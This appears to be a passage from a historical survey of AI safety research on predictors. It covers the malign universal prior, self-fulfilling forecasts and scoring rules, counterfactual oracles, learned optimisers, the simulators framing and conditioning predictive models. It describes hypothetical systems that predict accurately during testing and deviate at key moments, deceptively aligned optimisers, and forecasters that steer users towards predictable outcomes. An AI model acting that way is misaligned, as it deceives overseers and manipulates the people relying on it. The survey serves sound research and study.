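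If Christiano is right, removing AIXI's planner would not make the predictor safe to rely on. Even though the predictor would have no goals of its own, its forecasts could further the goals of hypothetical agents.

### Whether the data would expose the agents

In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth objected that a program that matches the camera's output and then deviates is dropped from the mixture as soon as the true bit arrives. He argued that, with enough data, Solomonoff's predictor does as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents who use their influence over its predictions lose that influence. This guarantee fails if people act on the forecasts. Wentworth concluded that the danger comes from the predictor's situation as much as from its hypotheses, and he expected a general solution to embeddedness to remove the danger.

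Christiano replied that the agents could limit their deviations to important decisions for which people never get feedback. He agreed that the problem would not matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a disaster. Solomonoff's error bound limits how often the agents can succeed, but not when. If the true hypothesis is 400 bits long, the predictor can give the correct bit a probability of one in a million or less at most 20 times ever. So few errors would be excellent in weather forecasting, but a single one could be enough to cause a disaster when someone is deciding whether to switch on a machine whose effects can't be undone.

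Xu also argues that a program can predict well and later deviate without an extra instruction saying when to deviate, so it need not be longer than a program that just predicts well. The program specifies a universe, and the agents in it work out for themselves that they should be accurate first and deviate later.

### What the agents would need to know and want

Christiano's agents must control their program's output without observing it. A critic who debated this with him five years after the essay thought they could not do so deliberately, because a Turing machine's rules for writing output are independent of the rules that run the simulated universe. In the critic's example, each of 80 output rules can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That allows 3^80 combinations, or about 10^38, and the agents have no evidence about which is the real one. For every machine that writes a 1 in some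 situation, an equally simple one writes a 0.

Christiano agreed that the agents would have to guess where the output rule reads from, but argued that a rule that reads a particular camera on Earth is also extremely unlikely. The agents can prepare many places at once, such as a repeated pattern or the most energetic event in their universe. They only need a better chance of controlling the output than a camera whose builders weren't trying to control it.

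The critic then estimated how many bits each step in Christiano's story would require: 18 for agents to evolve, 18 for them to be ready before the output starts, 40 for them to guess a channel correctly, 15 for them to decide to imitate important predictors, and 5 for them to deviate. The total is 96 bits, or 81 after he reduced the estimate for guessing the channel to 25. He estimated that a program that searches directly for important predictors, without agents, would require only 30 bits. Such a program would receive the same anthropic update and never deviate, so on these figures it would easily outweigh the agents. Christiano thought that agents could always find a pattern simpler to pick out than "an important predictor". Neither could measure these quantities, and the critic's own range for guessing the channel ran from 18 to 150 bits.

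The agents' motives are just as uncertain. Simulating other civilisations takes computing power that they could use for things they value at home. Xu replies that most of this computation would only have to be done once, however many targets they had. Groups with opposing goals might also cancel each other out. Xu suggests that 100 equally influential groups could avoid this if each acted with a probability of 1%, at a loss of less than 7 bits per group. That assumes a good deal of coordination between civilisations that can't communicate. But Christiano's argument requires only one sufficiently simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence the predictor, so showing that most civilisations wouldn't try does not refute it.

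### Predictors with limited computation

No real predictor can run programs that simulate universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses the speed prior, which also penalises a program for the logarithm of its running time. The penalty would be large for a program whose agents have to evolve, learn physics and simulate other worlds before they print anything useful. It would also be large for the true hypothesis in the table, which simulates our universe from its beginning. A fast predictor has to use approximations, so whether the argument applies to it depends on what those approximations contain.

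In 2016, Nate Soares of MIRI argued, according to a colleague, that anyone who builds a predictor that uses goal-directed reasoning probably has to understand such reasoning first. In his example, a machine predicting a person who is making plans can't simulate the person's brain atom by atom, so it might work out what the person wants and then use its own planning ability to find what they would do. People could trust the result only if they understood how that planning worked.

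A sceptic answered that a neural network could learn an approximate model of human thinking from data. A machine can predict the weather without a special faculty for weather, and the sceptic asked why predicting planners would be different. The colleague gave the example of a person who solves a hard mathematical problem by breaking it into parts. A machine predicting the answer would also have to decide which parts to work on, and if it did so efficiently, it would be planning at least as well as the person. This seemed clear when the machine had to predict the result of two weeks of human thought, but much less clear when it had to predict the result of one minute.

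They ended up agreeing that a network might learn to plan without anyone designing or understanding the planner inside it, but they still disagreed about whether people had to understand planning to make such a predictor safe. The colleague, who was not fully convinced by the argument she was defending, worried about a machine that plans well but is mediocre at working out people's goals. It might predict correctly throughout training and later produce a competent plan for the wrong goal. She expected a sufficiently accurate predictor to be safe, and thought the danger came from predictors that are good but imperfect. Christiano's essay raises the opposite worry, about a predictor with unlimited computation.

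The same disagreement reappeared in comments on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). One commenter proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction, limited to programs below a certain length and running time, with a similar error bound. Another replied that the time limit would exclude our universe as a hypothesis. The predictor would probably work by finding a program that predicted more efficiently, and that program might have goals and wait for a good moment to make a false forecast. Such a program would resemble a learned optimiser and could arise without a civilisation in another universe.

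The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), questioned whether the agents could understand their target. Using the universal prior takes enormous computing power, and the agents would need to understand its use well enough to control it with far less. One reply was that such gaps in computing power are common, since different algorithms for the same problem can vary greatly in efficiency. That makes the gap possible in general, but doesn't show that this particular problem has an efficient solution.

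Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed Xu's post, thought the problem threatens any powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, forms hypotheses directly about its own inputs, and can reason about which civilisations might be simulating it. She therefore considered it a mistake to blame Solomonoff induction. The AI would only need to infer what the simulators would want, without running the simulation. Much of the malign hypotheses' advantage over the true one comes from bridge rules, the parts of a hypothesis that connect a model of the world to the AI's inputs. Kosoy was developing a theory without bridge rules, which she said would remove this astronomical advantage but not eliminate malign hypotheses.

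Neural networks do not use the universal prior, but their design and training make them favour some patterns over others. According to Xu, Christiano applied roughly the same argument to this implicit prior. Kosoy's version would apply only if a network could reason elaborately about simulators and its conclusions changed its predictions. In his exchange with Wentworth, Christiano called the malign universal prior "unlikely to be very important in realistic cases". The problem arises only when the predictor is much weaker than the agents in its hypotheses, and he thought designers should avoid that situation for other reasons.

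### The debate since 2024

*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong, lists ten posts from between 2018 and 2025, including one titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Much of the recent discussion is about how far the argument depends on Solomonoff induction. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) argues that Solomonoff induction contributes little and that a more general argument can replace the original. If so, switching to a different prior would not be enough to avoid the problem. The general argument would also apply to people who suspect they are in a simulation, which makes it harder to treat the problem as a defect specific to predictors.

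Wyeth had long doubted the argument. He thought that if the best available reasoning suggests we may be in a simulation, then taking the possibility seriously is correct and nobody has attacked the predictor. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it is a machine inside the world it predicts. Its data could equally well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the true hypothesis needs extra bits to single out a predictor. The simulation hypothesis avoids most of those extra bits through the anthropic update. The flaw behind the anvil objection therefore also makes the malign prior possible.

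Wyeth calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and ours Predictoria. He quotes a comment in which Wei Dai supposes that the two have the same physics and that Adversaria runs a trillion copies of Predictoria. If specifying any one copy takes about as many bits as specifying the original, the copies together outweigh it by a trillion to one. Wyeth points out that the hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators intervene. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer as time passes, and a predictor in Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene, though this could take many years.

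He also lists what Adversaria would need. Its laws must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have vast computing power to spare. Predictoria must be computable, or the simulators couldn't copy it. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". He is not sure the question matters for AI safety.

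### Whether inner misalignment began with AIXI

Inner misalignment means that a trained system pursues a different objective from the one it was meant to learn. A commenter on Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objected that AIXI cannot model this problem, because its designers write the objective directly into the equation. Wyeth replied that the malign prior could produce similar behaviour. If a bad hypothesis has enough weight, AIXI may keep believing something false about where its reward comes from, and could behave as if it had the wrong goal. It would still be maximising expected reward, so strictly speaking only its beliefs would be wrong.

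Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, then remarked that inner misalignment "was first conceptualized in the AIXI framework". He gave no reference, but Christiano's essay fits the description. In it, agents with their own goals arise inside a system built only to predict, perform well while being tested, and deviate when that serves their goals. The essay appeared three years before researchers introduced the term "inner alignment" in work on learned optimisers. It concerns Solomonoff's predictor, without AIXI's planner, so Cohen's claim depends on a definition of the AIXI framework broad enough to include Solomonoff induction, such as Wyeth's.

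It is more doubtful that Christiano was first, because Tallinn had already raised the possibility of implicit goals in his 2011 emails to Karnofsky, though without reference to AIXI. Christiano contributed a mechanism that others could examine bit by bit.

The malign prior is an awkward example of inner misalignment, which usually means that training fails to produce the system the objective describes. Solomonoff's predictor is exactly the system its objective describes, but if Christiano is right, it is still dangerous. Some researchers therefore classify the problem as outer misalignment, a fault in the objective itself. Cohen does not consider inner misalignment a likely problem in highly advanced agents.

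## 2017–2019: Forecasts that change their subject, and optimisers inside trained predictors

Christiano's argument depends on civilisations inside a computer program. A predictor can also do harm in a more ordinary way, because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a newspaper publishes the predicted probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the published figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the actual chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or more, many depositors rush to withdraw their money and the actual chance is 99%.

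Both 5% and 99% are correct once the newspaper has published them, but they don't score equally well. A common measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A correct forecast of q has an expected loss of

$$H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The expected log loss is about 0.20 for the 5% forecast and 0.06 for the 99% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Someone who tries both forecasts and keeps the more accurate one will therefore choose the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank. Forecasts that come true because people act on them are called self-fulfilling.

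Whether a predictor acquires this preference depends on how people train it.

| How people train the predictor | What happens in the bank example |
|---|---|
| On a fixed set of old records | No forecast can change the records, so training favours neither forecast for its effects |
| By repeatedly moving its forecast towards what happened after the last one | It settles at 5% if it starts below 50%, and at 99% otherwise |
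| By trying many forecasts and keeping the one with the lowest loss | It forecasts 99% |

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. It treats the observed outcome as fixed, so it does not account for how a different forecast might have changed that outcome. When people instead keep whichever forecast scores best, their selection functions as a planner because it compares forecasts by their consequences. This is true even if the predictor is a single stored number with no planner inside it.

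Making a forecast can also make it less likely to come true. The LessWrong page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls such forecasts "self-refuting". Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it, so no forecast for these patients can be correct. Gradient descent would keep pushing the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that somehow learned to score as well as possible would forecast exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of the patients would die.

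### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle, which they described in 2017, removes the incentive to influence readers. After the oracle writes an answer, a random event occasionally erases it before anyone can see it. People then wait for the outcome and score the erased answer. If the event doesn't happen, they read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed score, which can be zero. Its expected score is then

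$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]=P(\text{erased})\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[S(\text{answer},\text{outcome})\mid\text{erased}\big]$$

Here S is any measure of accuracy. The answer can influence people only when they read it, and in those cases the score doesn't depend on it. If a run has a 5% chance when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle does best by answering 5%. Answering 99% would give an expected log loss of about 4.4.

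The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody received its answer. It would predict that 90% of the hospital's patients will die, but the staff would respond with extra care and only 20% would die. The prediction would be useful as a warning, though inaccurate as a forecast. An investor couldn't use this method to learn what a share will cost after everyone has read the forecast.

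People also have to do without the answers that are used to train the oracle. If the random event erases one answer in 100, then 10,000 questions produce only 100 scores. The erasure also has to be complete. If staff respond to a missing answer by asking a second oracle, the outcome may depend on the second oracle's answer, and several oracles could end up making one another's forecasts come true. Any other way for an erased answer to affect the world would bring back the original incentive.

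### The parable of Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019, Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, turned the argument about self-fulfilling forecasts into a story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". Predict-O-Matic is a machine that makes predictions about anything, and people act on them. An engineer considers what happens if the machine takes its own answer into account. The probability of an event given itself is one, so an answer that would come true if the machine gave it supports itself. When there are several such answers, the machine can't use evidence about the world to choose between them, yet it has to give one. Its choice then partly determines the future, although nobody gave it a goal.

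John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that learning algorithms don't normally take their own answers into account. They treat data about themselves like any other data, which is what he meant by "dualist". His example is a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, then realises that publishing a column saying so would make the price fall. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that would still be true after publication. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step that a programmer would have to build in.

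Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that the machine has to model its own predictions if the training data contain enough information about it. A network that reused its prediction machinery to do this would be simpler than one with a separate copy, and training tends to favour simple networks. Maxwell compared this to claiming that a compression program should compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself".

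Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, attributed much of his disagreement with Maxwell to their different assumptions about training. Maxwell had a fixed dataset in mind, while Finnveden was thinking of a machine that forecasts the future and learns from what happens next, so its forecasts can change the data used to judge it. He pointed out that a team might train a machine this way and believe it was doing ordinary supervised learning, when the method was closer to reinforcement learning.

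Even a predictor that doesn't account for its own influence can drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast. Vanessa Kosoy gave a model with two outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. When it predicts B, B always happens. The machine estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts it at that rate. If it starts by predicting B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate rises and it predicts B more often. Eventually it always predicts B. Demski described a similar process with a person who tends to do what the machine predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the predictions settle into ones that work well as suggestions.

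Maxwell later argued, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, that a machine could make self-fulfilling prophecies simply because it believed in "superpredictors". A commenter on his first post had given an example in which the machine has picked up the crude belief that the box on its owner's desk makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks the box how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low figure would make the owner neglect the backups and switch to paper, so the machine expects the box to give one. The machine is the box, so it gives a low figure, which turns out to be right.

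### Scoring rules when forecasts have effects

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Log loss has this property, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy stated the assumption of no effect in 1956, and that most later work on scoring rules also makes it. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), Chan showed that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in his model.

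Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a forecaster who maximises a proper score will at least choose a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is correct after publication. In general the answer is no. The 99% forecast in the first bank example was self-consistent only because small changes to the figure had no effect on depositors. In their version, the probability of a run varies smoothly with the forecast p:

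$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Of these, 10% and 90% have the lowest expected log loss, about 0.33. A forecast of about 97% does better, with a loss of 0.25, even though the true probability of a run is then only about 94%. The penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the benefit from making a run more likely, and so easier to predict, grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. For small exaggerations, the benefit is therefore larger than the penalty.

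Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in some situations, including some with only one self-consistent forecast. They also simulated 948 randomly generated worlds with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, out of a possible 1.41 or so. The probabilities in these toy worlds depended linearly on the forecast, so the average is weak evidence of how far a real forecaster would stray.

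With only two possible outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the forecast's error as small as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But the rewards under such a rule vary enormously. An expert might earn millions of dollars for an accurate forecast near 2/3 and a few cents for one near 1/2, so a model trained this way might predict very poorly near 1/2. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case.

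Another option is to correct the forecast while holding the world's response fixed, then let people respond to the new forecast, and repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to a self-consistent forecast, though which one depends on the starting point. This removes the pressure towards easily predictable outcomes, but the process can still settle on a forecast of the bank run.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response means the forecaster no longer has to predict how people will react, but its forecasts can still influence which response they choose. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, a good outcome has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. An honest forecaster would lead the user to choose the better action, and its expected log loss would be 0.69. If it falsely gives the better action a 20% chance, the user chooses the other action,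 whose outcome is more predictable, and the forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.56.

Hudson's solution uses two predictors and gives each its own score minus the other's. If one steers the user towards a more predictable action, both can forecast the outcome more easily, so the one that steered gains no advantage. The proof assumes both know the true probabilities. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, networks trained without this competition became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about the full set of actions. Competition prevented this, and one version of it also removed manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

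### Searches that training might produce

Training on fixed data removes the incentive to change outcomes, but it doesn't determine how the trained system works inside. Hudson lists learned search as one way a predictor might come to choose forecasts for their effects. The idea comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues published in 2019. They asked when training would produce a learned optimiser, which is a search process inside the model with its own objective.

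One reason to expect trained networks to search is that search can replace many memorised answers. A network that gives the shortest route between any two of 1,000 towns could store about 500,000 routes, or it could store the map and a short procedure for searching it. The second network is much simpler and still works when a road closes. Search can also help with prediction, since a machine may predict people's plans by doing its own planning, as Soares had argued.

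Training selects the search by its results on the training data, so many objectives could survive. A route-finder that minimises distance and one that minimises the number of turns give the same answers if the shortest route in the training data always has the fewest turns. They can differ only on maps where this isn't true. Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about an optimiser that can recognise that it is being trained and has an objective about the outside world. Like the agents in the malign prior, it could perform well at first to avoid being changed, then pursue its own objective.

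In 2019 the evidence for optimisers inside trained predictors was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since found internal optimisation and looking ahead, but in different networks. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues reported that small transformers, the type of network used for language models, had learned an internal optimisation procedure while training only to predict artificial sequences. The transformers used it to fit a simple model to each sequence as they read it. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that a network from the chess program Leela represented moves two turns ahead when choosing its next one, although it had no separate search program.

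Lauro Langosco and colleagues had shown that a trained agent can learn the wrong objective. They trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. But those agents learned from reward, and a simple habit of running right explains their mistake as well as a search would. The transformers did learn to optimise, but they optimised the fit of a forecasting model. None of these experiments found a pure predictor with aims in the outside world.

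### Byrnes on powerful predictors

Most early work on learned optimisers focused on reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes was one of the few people to ask what would happen if self-supervised learning alone produced a very capable system. In 2019 he hoped that a system trained only to predict might be safe because it never reasoned about the consequences of its own output. People could then ask it how a person would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI.

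He soon found a possible flaw. A predictor might score a candidate answer by simulating what would follow and estimating how plausible that is. It could then reject a likely answer because it leads to something surprising, and so take consequences into account without anyone training it to. This possibility ruled out the firm guarantee he wanted. By 2021 he regarded this behaviour as an ordinary reasoning error that further training would probably correct.

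By then he had also come to think that general intelligence probably requires reinforcement learning. He was interested in a predictor as one component of a larger agent. He expected that agent to be dangerous by default, and he wanted to know whether the predictor could at least be kept from adding dangers of its own.

Byrnes pointed out that most of what people call predictive learning is "postdictive". When GPT-3 learned to guess the next word of a text, somebody had already written that word, so the guess couldn't change it. He also thought that backpropagation, the method that calculates how each parameter of a network affects its error, offered some protection. Suppose running the network accidentally corrupted the computer's record of the error, making it look smaller. Backpropagation works from the intended formula and ignores this effect, so training wouldn't reinforce it, whereas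 training by trial and error would keep any change that lowered the recorded error, whatever the reason.

These protections fail if people feed the predictor's guesses back into its data. In Byrnes's example, traders secretly read a predictor's expectations about share prices and act on them, so the falls it expects often turn into rises. The predictor gradually stops expecting falls. Byrnes advised against acting on a predictor's internal guesses without giving it that information.

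Byrnes thought that training a predictor might well produce a learned optimiser, but that the optimiser would usually be harmless. It might search through different ways of processing its data and choose between them by an imperfect standard. It would then make some bad guesses, which he called a problem of capability rather than safety. The system would become dangerous if it chose its internal steps for their effects outside the computation.

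Byrnes considered deception much more plausible in a robot that learns from reward than in a postdictive learner. A robot that manufactures goods has to plan in the real world, because it may need to substitute materials, negotiate with suppliers or repair itself. Once training has produced these abilities, the simplest successful robot might use them for a very simple goal, such as turning every pixel of its camera white. It would still do its job during training, as a means to that goal. A postdictive learner doesn't need to plan actions, so Byrnes expected a version without that ability to be simpler and to score just as well. He called it a low-confidence hunch that training would produce such a version, and he was less optimistic about deep neural networks, whose internal calculations are hard to follow.

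Hubinger objected that a deceptive model need not gain anything during training from its effects on the world. Training might find it simply because it is easy to describe. He also suspected that a predictor can't leave out real-world planning, since building models and searching over strategies may already supply most of that ability. Another commenter noted that a good predictor of text has to understand manipulation, because people write about security exploits and AI safety. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a system could predict what manipulators do while treating the world as something it only observes. A model trained on human writing needs knowledge of planning to predict people's plans well, so the disagreement is about whether it would use that knowledge only for those predictions.

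## 2020–2023: Language models that predict and act with the same machinery

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and users soon found that they could use what it had learned about planning without building a separate planner. Given any text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token. A short program samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text opens like a general's campaign diary, this loop is likely to write a campaign plan. If another program carries out the commands in the text, the plan affects the world.

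AIXI needs a planner because its predictor takes the agent's actions as input and forecasts only percepts. GPT-3 learns to predict both percepts and actions in the same way, because its training data includes written accounts of people's work that describe what they saw and what they did next. It can therefore produce an action by predicting what someone in that position would do, without comparing the consequences of several actions.

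The quality of a language model's output depends on who seems to be producing it. One user got a poor answer from GPT-3, told it to imitate a far smarter version of itself, and got the correct answer at once, though only the context had changed. Choosing a predictor's context to get a desired behaviour is a form of conditioning.

### The simulator and its characters

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed a vocabulary for such systems in the essay "Simulators", which calls the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra. janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may show only that the character it was simulating did not know the answer.

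The essay's main claim about goals is the "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor must still predict incompetent people accurately, so its characters are not necessarily more capable. The model also does not need to share its characters' goals, and will continue a story in which the villain's scheme fails as readily as one in which it succeeds.

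janus argued that this makes GPT a poor fit for the category of agent. If it were an agent whose goal was to predict text, one would expect it to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to resist shutdown. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent behaves this way when it uses the delusion box. But training never rewards GPT for the effects of its output because, as Byrnes also pointed out, the text it learns to predict already exists.

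Generative adversarial networks lack this protection. One network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. The first is scored only on the images it produces, so if it draws hands badly, it can score better by leaving them out. janus described one such network, trained on anime, whose characters always hid their hands. GPT's training isn't perfectly short-sighted either, because it adjusts the calculations at each position in a text partly to improve predictions at later positions.

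In janus's view, Bostrom's other categories fit GPT no better. An oracle should give true answers, but GPT gives likely continuations, and on the internet a question is often followed by a wrong answer or another question. People can get GPT to behave like an oracle, a genie, a tool or an agent by giving it a suitable context.

janus gave three reasons why safety researchers had concentrated on agents. There were theoretical arguments that agents with almost any goal are dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which tends to produce agents, looked like the way to general intelligence in the 2010s. And agents are so useful that people would probably build them. AIXI is not among these reasons. The list is a later recollection, but it agrees with what MIRI's researchers wrote at the time, since their main arguments also worked without AIXI.

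The essay also says that the limit of self-supervised learning had received surprisingly little attention compared with the limit of reinforcement learning. Solomonoff's idealized perfect predictor, which is decades older than AIXI, is a partial exception, and Christiano had already asked in 2016 what would happen if people relied on it. But theorists mostly treated it as a component of an agent or a source of forecasts, and few asked what it would generate if someone fed its output back in as input. AIXI's division into a predictor and a planner may have contributed to this gap by making it seem that nothing would act until someone added a planner.

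### What the simulator view predicts

A later reviewer of the essay thought its main claim was wrong. The reviewer took simulating something to mean working out how it develops from one moment to the next, and argued that predicting text does not require this. The reviewer's example was a web page that prints a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The page's writer started with the text, but a model reading from left to right sees the hash first, so simulating the writer would not help it predict the text. Predicting text can therefore require abilities that the text's writer did not need.

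The reviewer had also seen people draw false conclusions from the essay. Some believed that language models could never outperform people because the models only imitated them, but models had since outperformed people on some tasks. Others thought that developers could safely scale models up indefinitely, since a larger model would only imitate its training data more faithfully.

Defenders answered that the essay says almost nothing about the model's internal workings. In their reading, the text is what develops over time, and the model supplies the rule for adding the next token. The reviewer replied that this described too many systems to be informative, since DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero also works through a game move by move. One defender said the systems use their context differently. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, a text predictor outputs its best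 estimate of Carlsen's next move, whereas AlphaZero plays the move it rates most likely to win. janus later called the essay's claims mostly obvious and said that people who found them controversial had usually misread them.

Even on the defenders' reading, the essay gives only limited support to the harmless-predictor view. It implies that a predictor need not have goals of its own if training has produced the kind of system its objective describes. But a simulated criminal's plan can be as effective as a real criminal's. One commentator imagined someone asking for the best way to obtain paperclips and receiving a program that would turn the model into a paperclip-maximising agent if a foolish user ran it.

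OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the essay appeared. It had used human ratings to train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. Some writers described the result as a simulator that now nearly always plays the same character. If they are right, the goals that matter for safety are that character's goals, which people have shaped with reward.

### Conditioning on a result

A predictor can also act on a stated score. Suppose there are two options. A safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. A planner compares the averages, 5 and 1, and takes the safe action. Now suppose someone trains a predictor on records of past choices and their payoffs, and asks which action goes with a payoff of 10. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action *a* is

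$$P(a\mid R=10)=\frac{P(a)\,P(R=10\mid a)}{\sum_b P(b)\,P(R=10\mid b)}$$

The safe action never yields 10, so the predictor always chooses the gamble, even if people in the records rarely gambled. Its forecast is correct, because everyone who received 10 had gambled. But conditioning on a payoff of 10 leaves out the nine in ten gamblers who received nothing.

| Payoff requested | Action chosen | Average payoff received |
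|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gamble | 1 |
| 5 | Safe action | 5 |
| 0 | Gamble | 1 |

A user could try each request and find that 5 gives the best average, but the user would then be doing the planning. The two methods differ here because a payoff of 10 depends partly on luck. If every action had a fixed payoff, asking for the highest one would select the same action as planning.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to predict the actions in records of play. Each record was a sequence of states, actions and returns, where the return at each step is the total reward still to come. To use the trained network as an agent, they supplied a desired return and let it predict what to do. On Atari games, simulated control tasks and a puzzle called Key-to-Door, the method matched or beat the leading model-free methods that learn from recorded data. It did so without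 estimating the value of each action or searching through possible futures. These results might not carry over to tasks where the score depends heavily on chance, because a high return in the records may reflect luck rather than a good choice of action.

janus saw the Decision Transformer as proof that a predictor can outperform the behaviour in its training data. There are limits to this. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, names "trajectory stitching" as the method's central limitation. Suppose one record runs from A to B and ends with no reward, while another runs from C through B to D and earns 10. A planner with a model of the routes can combine them and go from A through B to D. The predictor has never seen a return of 10 follow A, so it may not find the route. Later variants try to fix this or change what the network conditions on. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes versions that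 use demonstrations of a task or desired future states, and concludes from this work that the choice of condition is central to how well such systems generalise.

Conditioning can also be safer than planning. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Jozdien, points out that a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, while a planner ranks them by how good they are. A text predictor asked for a lot of paperclips therefore describes somebody buying them in a shop, because that is a likely way to get them.

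Suppose the earlier example had a third option, a reckless scheme that always pays 11. In the records, one person in 100,000 tried the scheme, 10% gambled, and the rest took the safe action. A planner that maximizes payoff always chooses the scheme. A predictor asked for a payoff of at least 10 chooses the gamble about 999 times in 1,000, because lucky gamblers are far more common in the records than schemers. But if the user asks for 11, the predictor always chooses the scheme, because only the scheme pays enough. The predictor avoids the scheme only by staying close to what people ordinarily do, and a demanding enough request removes that protection.

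Reward training can fall between conditioning and planning. When developers train a language model with reward, they often add a penalty for moving away from the original predictor's probabilities. If *r*(*a*) is an action's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under this rule is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;P(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

In the example, the scheme has a probability of about 0.4% when β is 1, and about 64% when β is 0.5. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the planner's choice. So the same formula covers a system that mostly imitates people and one that ruthlessly pursues reward, and a modest change in β can move a system most of the way from the first to the second.

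### Which author the predictor infers

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) asks whether people could use powerful predictors safely by carefully choosing what to condition them on. It treats a language model as a model of the world plus a model of a "camera", the process that collects text from the internet. A prompt is an observation through that camera. The language model infers what hidden state of the world probably produced the observation, then predicts what the camera would record next.

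The inference can also go from later events to earlier ones. If somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. The inference also depends on what other information the model has. Given that Hubinger had left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family, but if its information included that he had grown up there, it might infer that there had been an earthquake.

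The authors worry most about a predictor that infers that another AI wrote the text. Suppose it believes that AI systems will write 1% of research papers in some future year, and that they are 1,000 times as likely as people to write a paper of a certain quality. Someone who asks for a paper that good has made an AI the probable author, since

$$\frac{0.01\times 1000}{0.01\times 1000+0.99\times 1}\approx 0.91$$

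If the predictor also expects some of those AI systems to be hostile and to hide it, an accurate forecast may contain whatever a hostile system would write. The more impressive the paper a user requests, the more strongly the predictor will infer that an AI system wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing conditions that point to human authors, but people can condition only on observable data, such as a web address and a date, and the predictor may still assign some probability to somebody having faked them.

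Jozdien considered a simulated character that suspects it is in a simulation and has preferences about the world outside. It could behave well until it saw evidence that people were relying on the model, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody had been able to factorise. Like the civilisations in Christiano's argument, it would predict accurately to serve its own ends, but a prompt could produce it without a program that simulates a whole universe.

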